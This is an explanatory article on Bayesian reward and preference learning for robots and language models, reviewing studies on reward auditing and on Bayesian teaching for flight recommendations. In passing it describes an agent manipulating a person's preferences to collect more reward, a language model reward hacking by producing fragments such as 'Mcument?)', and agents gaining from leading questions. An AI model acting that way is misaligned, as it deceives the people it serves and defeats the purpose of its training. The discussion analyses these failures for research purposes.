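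Methods for tracking drift in preferences already make choices of this kind, since a forgetting factor gives more weight to people's latest wishes. If the robot manipulated people into those wishes, the forgetting factor also discards the evidence that they used to object.

The last objective in the table comes closest to avoiding a choice. It lets an agent act only if the outcome is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one that can't be made better under one set of preferences without becoming worse under another. On the pavement, the people who mind stepping aside would rule out the direct route. But any reachable set of preferences, however strange, can rule out a policy, and in several of Carroll and colleagues' examples the agent can do nothing at all. The rule also needs a definition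 of doing nothing, which is hard to give for a robot that is already part of daily life in a town.

### Why more data doesn't settle it

Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every set of preferences the person could come to have. The pavement problem is an example. It differs from the ambiguity between the two ramps, where the staff wanted one thing and a second building showed what it was. In the pavement problem, the robot already knows what people want at the start, during each trip and at the end, so visiting more towns would not help it choose between the three totals.

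Their main example shows that the mathematics doesn't settle the question either. Bob doesn't want an agent to show him conspiracy theories, and rates the first exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into a believer, who rates each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, an agent that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them does better by showing him the theories three or more times. Most people would call this manipulation. If the agent is instead a physiotherapy coach, and Bob hates the first session but is glad of every later one, the numbers can be identical, yet many people would want the coach to persist. The two cases differ in whether people judge the change in Bob to be legitimate, and the rewards and transition probabilities don't include that judgement.

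Engineers could compare the town centre with a similar one that has no robots, and use statistics to estimate how much of the change in people's preferences the robot caused. They would still have to decide whether the people who stopped minding have adapted, as people do to buses, or have given up.

Carroll and colleagues' examples are toy problems with invented numbers. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would, and some of the failures depend on the values chosen. The researchers also leave out people's preferences about being influenced, such as a wish not to be worn down, which could settle some cases if an agent could learn them. They are cautiously optimistic, because even without a theory of whose preferences count, people manage to help friends and children whose wishes change. An agent might reach similarly acceptable compromises, but its designers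 would have to choose them openly, since any update rule favors some preferences over others, even if the designers never considered which should count.

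## Has this been tried with language models?

Researchers who apply these ideas to language models have to decide what counts as an environment, as evidence and as a reward, because a chatbot doesn't have the delivery robot's map or its few reward weights.

For a language model, the environment is the stream of prompts, the tools the model can use and the people who use it. Moving from recipe questions to medical questions is a little like moving from the campus to the town centre. Researchers often treat a single exchange as a one-step decision, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. Nothing follows the response, so these environments can differ only in which prompts come up and what the possible responses are like. They can't differ in where actions lead, as the two buildings with ramps did.

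In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the evidence about the intended reward is mostly comparisons between two responses. Developers usually interpret these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model with two options. They fit a reward model, usually a neural network that scores each response, to the comparisons. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for differing too much from its starting version. The reward model is normally a single estimate that doesn't include how certain each part of it is.

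### Retraining a reward model and updating a belief

As training changes the language model's responses, the reward model has to score kinds of text that none of its comparisons included. This is similar to meeting a new environment, except that the agent's own training produced the change. Developers can collect comparisons of the new responses and retrain the reward model. Whether this counts as updating a belief depends on whether the retrained model still takes the old comparisons into account.

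Suppose the only unknown is how much people value a polite greeting, and the evidence is a set of reports, each with an error variance of 1. The developers have 100 old reports that average 2 and 10 new ones that average 0.

| What the developers do | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Train on all 110 reports | 1.82 |
| Train on the 10 new reports until the fit is best | 0 |
| Update a posterior that started from a flat prior | 1.82, with a standard deviation of 0.10 |

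Training on everything gives the same estimate as the posterior, but the developers have to keep all the data and don't learn how uncertain the estimate is. Training on the new reports alone discards the old ones, even if it starts from the old estimate. Stopping early would leave the estimate between 2 and 0, at a point that depends on the number of training steps and not on the strength of the old evidence. If people have changed their minds, an estimate near 0 may be right, which is why non-stationary direct preference optimisation discounts old comparisons.

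Several groups have put a distribution over a language model's reward. Cai, Yuan and colleagues, in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, infer the reward directly from each demonstration. They argue that ordinary methods model only the difference between a chosen and a rejected response. Yang and colleagues trained Bayesian reward models in 2024 to limit over-optimisation, in which a language model exploits errors in its reward model. Bou, Patel and colleagues built a method that carries a posterior from one batch to the next, and according to their comparison in *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), neither of the other two methods does this.

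### Recovering a reward from a model's behaviour

Bou and colleagues, who presented their work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, want to audit a language model by inferring the objective it appears to follow. That objective may differ from the one people intended, but the same mathematics is used to infer either. The researchers can also check their result, because they can choose the model's objective themselves.

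In their main experiment, the objective was to avoid toxic text. They started with small language models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters and later added one with 8 billion. They trained a copy of each model, the "expert", with a reward that was high when an automatic classifier gave the text a low toxicity score. Both the original and the expert continued the same prompts for about 20 tokens, or roughly 15 words. The task was to infer the expert's reward from these pairs of continuations, without using the classifier.

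The candidate rewards are linear. The features φ are numbers that the language model itself uses to represent text, averaged over the continuation, and w is the list of weights. The method treats every pair as a comparison that the expert's text won:

P(expert's text wins | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α w · (φ_expert − φ_original)))

where α has the role of β and stays fixed. A feature with the same value in both texts cancels out, as lava did on maps without lava.

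Nobody compared the two texts. A pair counts as a preference for the expert's continuation even when both are harmless, and in some pairs the original may be less toxic. Bou and colleagues rely on the noise in the formula to account for such cases.

Each weight has a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and the researchers approximate the posterior by variational inference with an independent Gaussian for each weight. The same simplification made the robot with the two ramps seven times too certain. The researchers divide the pairs into five equal rounds, fit the Gaussians to one round, and use the result as the prior for the next.

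After each round, they measure how far the posterior has contracted by adding up the logarithms of the variances:

log-determinant = ln σ₁² + ln σ₂² + … + ln σ_d²

for d weights. A lower total means a narrower posterior. In the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, this number fell in every round. The predictions also became more accurate and better calibrated as the rounds went on.

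### Does contraction show that the reward is right?

Bou and colleagues suggest that a contracting posterior is evidence that the reward is becoming identifiable, and that an expanding one would be a sign of conflicting data or a faulty model. With their formula, however, the posterior can't expand if the fitting procedure finds the best Gaussian. The logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability curves downwards everywhere, so every comparison increases the precision of the weights it involves.

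Conflicting evidence can even make the posterior narrower than consistent evidence does. For example, with a single weight whose prior variance is 1 and ten comparisons in which the feature differs by 1, the variance falls to about 0.4 if all ten go the same way, but to about 0.3 if five go each way, because the even split concentrates the posterior near zero. A narrower posterior therefore shows that evidence has arrived, but finding out whether the candidate rewards are any good requires a check on new data.

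The researchers also compared the five rounds with a single round on Llama-3.2-1B:

| Measure | Single round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the expert's text gets the higher reward | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| Chance that a harmless text gets a higher reward than a toxic one | 0.795 | 0.832 |
| Uncertainty about single texts that comes from the weights | 0.127 | 0.068 |
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |

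They describe the posterior after five rounds as dramatically more identifiable. The log-determinant exaggerates the difference because it sums over many weights. Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers, and if each has one weight, a weight's typical standard deviation was only 16% lower after five rounds than after one.

Exact updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so the gap between the single round and the five rounds needs explaining. The simplest explanation would be that the single round used only a fifth of the data. If the prior variance was 1, the single round raised the typical precision from 1 to 1.10 and the five rounds raised it to 1.55, which is about what five times as much data would do. If the single round did use less data, the table shows the benefit of more data rather than of sequential updating. If it used all the data,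 the gap must come from the approximation or from the amount of fitting.

Comparing log-determinants between models is risky for the same reason. Bou and colleagues take the lower total for the 8-billion-parameter model, −1,285, as a sign that larger models make the reward more identifiable. That model represents text with 4,096 numbers, so its average per weight is −0.31, compared with −0.44 for the smaller model. With equal priors, the typical weight would be less certain in the larger model. Some other measures better support the claim about size. The larger model's inferred reward was much better at separating toxic from harmless texts (0.916 against 0.832), and it ranked more pairs correctly (77.3% against 75.2%), but its predicted probabilities for pairs were slightly less well calibrated.

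The calibration figures for pairs are hard to interpret. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of an outcome and the actual result (1 or 0). A wrongly ranked pair contributes at least 0.25, so with 24.8% of pairs wrong, the score can't be lower than 0.062. The reported score is 0.053, so the two figures must describe different sets of predictions, probably because the researchers rescaled the probabilities before calculating the Brier score. The figures for single texts don't have this problem.

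### Detecting unfamiliar text

A robot that keeps a posterior can tell that it knows nothing about lava. Bou and colleagues looked for something similar by inserting irrelevant keywords into prompts and checking whether the reward became less certain about the resulting texts. They used three signals to pick out the affected texts, and scored each by the chance that it would rank an affected text above a normal one, so that 0.5 is guessing:

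- toxicity according to an automatic classifier: about 0.55 to 0.58
- average reward under the posterior: about 0.63 to 0.71
- variance of the reward under the posterior: about 0.86 to 0.88

An agent that kept only its average reward would have missed many of the texts found using the variance. This is the paper's clearest demonstration that keeping a distribution is useful.

The researchers also report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of the reward and how far a text's features are from those in the training data. The correlation is high partly because of how the variance is calculated. The variance of a linear reward with independent weights is σ₁²φ₁² + σ₂²φ₂² + …, which is large for any text with extreme features. If the variances of the weights are all similar, this sum is already close to a measure of distance. The variance would be just as high for an unusual text if the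 model had learned very little from the evidence. And as with the robot that couldn't tell wet grass from dry, the variance can't reflect a difference between texts that the features don't capture.

### Training on the inferred reward

Bou and colleagues then trained the original language models on the inferred reward to see whether it would have the same effect as the classifier. They compared the results with those of the experts, which had been trained on the classifier. The original models had produced toxic text in 12% to 26% of continuations of high-risk prompts, and most experts did so in 2% or less.

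With the reward from round 1, Llama-3.2-1B learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And" and "Mcument?)", which is a case of reward hacking. With the rewards from rounds 2 to 5, the continuations were fluent and on topic, and toxicity fell about as far as it did with the classifier. The paper graphs these reductions, averaged over five runs.

A reward's accuracy on ready-made pairs may be a poor predictor of how well it will work in training. If the single-round reward in the table resembles the one from round 1, a reward that ranked 76% of pairs correctly failed badly, while one that ranked 75% correctly worked. Both models in the original pairs wrote more or less coherent text, so the comparisons provided little information about fragments. Training then pushed the language model towards texts that no comparison had covered, much as the robot's shortest route took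 it through lava.

More pairs of the same kind couldn't have shown directly that people dislike fragments. They may have helped by correcting weights that round 1 had set largely by chance, leaving the language model fewer errors to exploit. The penalty for straying from the starting version would also have discouraged fragments, though it applied in round 1 as well.

The researchers trained the language model on the posterior mean of the reward, so the uncertainty they had measured had no effect on what it learned. They could have subtracted a penalty for the reward's variance, similar to the risk-averse planning that Brown and colleagues proposed for robots. This might have prevented the fragments in round 1, since the variance was good at picking out unusual text, but they didn't test this.

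### Five rounds, one environment

Bou and colleagues made the five rounds by splitting one collection of pairs into equal parts, so every round has the same kinds of prompts, the same two models and the same objective. This is like giving the robot in the grass and lava example five batches of data from the same map. The experiment shows that a posterior over thousands of weights can be carried from one round to the next, but a new round couldn't reveal the weight of a feature that had been missing before, or separate two features that had always varied together.

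A second task makes the results somewhat more general. The researchers used an existing reward model for helpfulness in place of the toxicity classifier and tried to recover it in the same way. The inferred reward ranked 72.5% of pairs correctly with the 1-billion-parameter model and 72.9% with the larger one. But they inferred the helpfulness reward from scratch instead of starting from the toxicity posterior, so the two tasks weren't successive environments for one set of beliefs.

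To use the method for the intended reward, developers would replace the expert's texts with ones that people had chosen. The formula would stay the same, but developers would lose the known answer that Bou and colleagues used to check their results. People's mistakes would also matter more, because a classifier applies the same standard every time. Bou and colleagues list the linear rewards, the fixed features, the automatic classifier and the small models as limitations.

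### Learning a traveller's preferences in conversation

A language model can also adapt to someone during a conversation without any change to its weights. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this when they recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which one the user wanted. Each flight has a departure time, duration, number of stops and price.

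The simulated user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of the four features and always picks the flight with the highest weighted total. Excluding the user whose weights are all 0 leaves 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users. With so few candidates, the researchers could compute the exact posterior after each choice. Their "Bayesian assistant" starts with all 624 equally likely, rules out users who would have chosen differently, and recommends a flight using the average weights of the rest.

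Each set of flights is a small environment, and a new set can separate explanations that an old one could not. In the paper's illustration, a user first picks a nonstop flight of 4 hours 24 minutes for $750 over two cheaper flights that are longer and have more stops. The user could be avoiding stops or long journeys. In the next round, the user picks a flight of 5 hours 5 minutes for $370 over one of 5 hours 20 minutes for $290. Both have one stop, so a dislike of stops can't explain this choice. The user must care about the 15 minutes, unless departure times played a part or the user likes paying more, which the simulation allows.

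After every round, Qiu and colleagues tested the recommendations on 100 new sets of flights. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most of the language models hardly improved after the first round. People improved more than most of the models but also fell well short of the Bayesian assistant. Qiu and colleagues tried several remedies on Gemma 2 9B, including asking it to reason step by step, describing the flights in numbers, and extending the conversation to 30 rounds. None of these remedies made a meaningful difference.

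These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the results don't show what current models can do. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether their remedy would also help larger models or those trained to reason in words.

### Why wrong guesses taught more than right answers

The remedy was to train models on example conversations. In one version, the assistant in the examples always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, which Qiu and colleagues call Bayesian teaching, the examples contained the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, many of which were wrong.

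| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

These are accuracies after five rounds. The models trained on the guesses also chose the same flight as the Bayesian assistant about 80% of the time.

Qiu and colleagues had expected the Bayesian assistant's guesses to teach models to stay uncertain when they have little evidence. The guesses might also work better than correct answers for a simple statistical reason. In the first round, nothing in the conversation reveals what the user wants, so a model can't learn to produce the correct answer from what it has seen. The Bayesian assistant's later recommendations depend only on the flights and choices so far, which the model can see, so a model that copies them has a consistent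 rule to learn.

Models trained only on flights also did much better than untrained ones on flights with two to eight features, on hotels, and on shopping for real products described in ordinary language. Bayesian teaching still beat training on correct answers, though by less for shopping, where training directly on shopping conversations worked even better. The shopping result matters most for applications because it would be hard to list every possible preference there and compute an exact posterior.

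van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, say these results suggest that language models can internalise the core principles of Bayesian inference. The accuracy figures are consistent with this, but a model could also match most of the assistant's recommendations with some cruder rule.

To find out what the models believed, Qiu and colleagues asked them to rate the user's preference on each feature from 1 to 5. Before training, the flight implied by a model's ratings matched its actual recommendation less than half the time. Bayesian teaching made Gemma's and Llama's ratings more accurate and more consistent with their recommendations. Qwen's recommendations improved a great deal, but the recommendations derived from its ratings were no more accurate than before. Asking Qwen about its beliefs would therefore have misled an engineer about how much the model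 had learned.

### Real travellers

The researchers also asked 500 people to state their preferences and then choose flights in five rounds. All the assistants were less accurate with people than with simulated users, because people's choices didn't always match their stated preferences. The untrained language models did well from the start, since they could predict that most people want cheap flights, but they didn't improve with further evidence. The models trained by Bayesian teaching improved and were more accurate than the Bayesian assistant.

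Qiu and colleagues conclude that language models handle noise better than the explicit calculation does. The comparison is a little unfair, because their Bayesian assistant assumes that users never make mistakes. Like the ellipsoid method, it can permanently rule out a user's real preferences after one careless choice. The result may be better read as another case of misspecification, in which an exact update performed badly because its model of people was wrong.

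What a model learns about a traveller exists only in that conversation, and the experiment didn't carry it into later ones. The model can see all the evidence at every step, so it doesn't need to compress its beliefs, and the study doesn't show how it could.

Language models may also not update like Bayesians in general. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, reports that they pass the relevant tests only in part. Their predictions change with the order of the examples in the prompt, whereas exact Bayesian updating about a fixed reward gives the same answer in any order. Another test is whether a model's current prediction equals the average of the predictions it will make after seeing more data. The argument that a Bayesian agent can't expect to gain from leading questions depends on this property. The argument may therefore not apply to an agent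 whose updates happen inside a language model, and such an agent might gain by asking people leading questions.

### How much of the scheme works at this scale?

| Part of the scheme | Evidence with language models |
|---|---|
| Keeping a distribution over the reward | Bou and colleagues did this for linear rewards on fixed features, with models of up to 8 billion parameters |
| Using one posterior as the next prior | They did this for five rounds drawn from one collection of pairs |
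| Combining choices made among different options | Qiu and colleagues trained models to approximate this within one conversation |
| Learning about a feature that earlier rounds lacked | Neither study tested this |
| Learning from people's own choices | Qiu and colleagues did this with 500 people, over five choices each |
| Acting cautiously where the reward is uncertain | The variance picked out unusual text, but training ignored it |
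| Following preferences that change | Son and colleagues did this with simulated changes and a single estimate, not a posterior |

The two main studies each tested a different half of the scheme. Bou and colleagues carried an explicit posterior forward but never changed the environment. Qiu and colleagues changed the options in every round, but their language model had no explicit posterior to carry forward. Neither study used a posterior over all the weights of a neural reward model, the kind of reward developers usually train. Neither tested whether a belief about what people want, learned from one kind of work, such as answering questions, was uncertain about the right things when applied to another, such as using tools.
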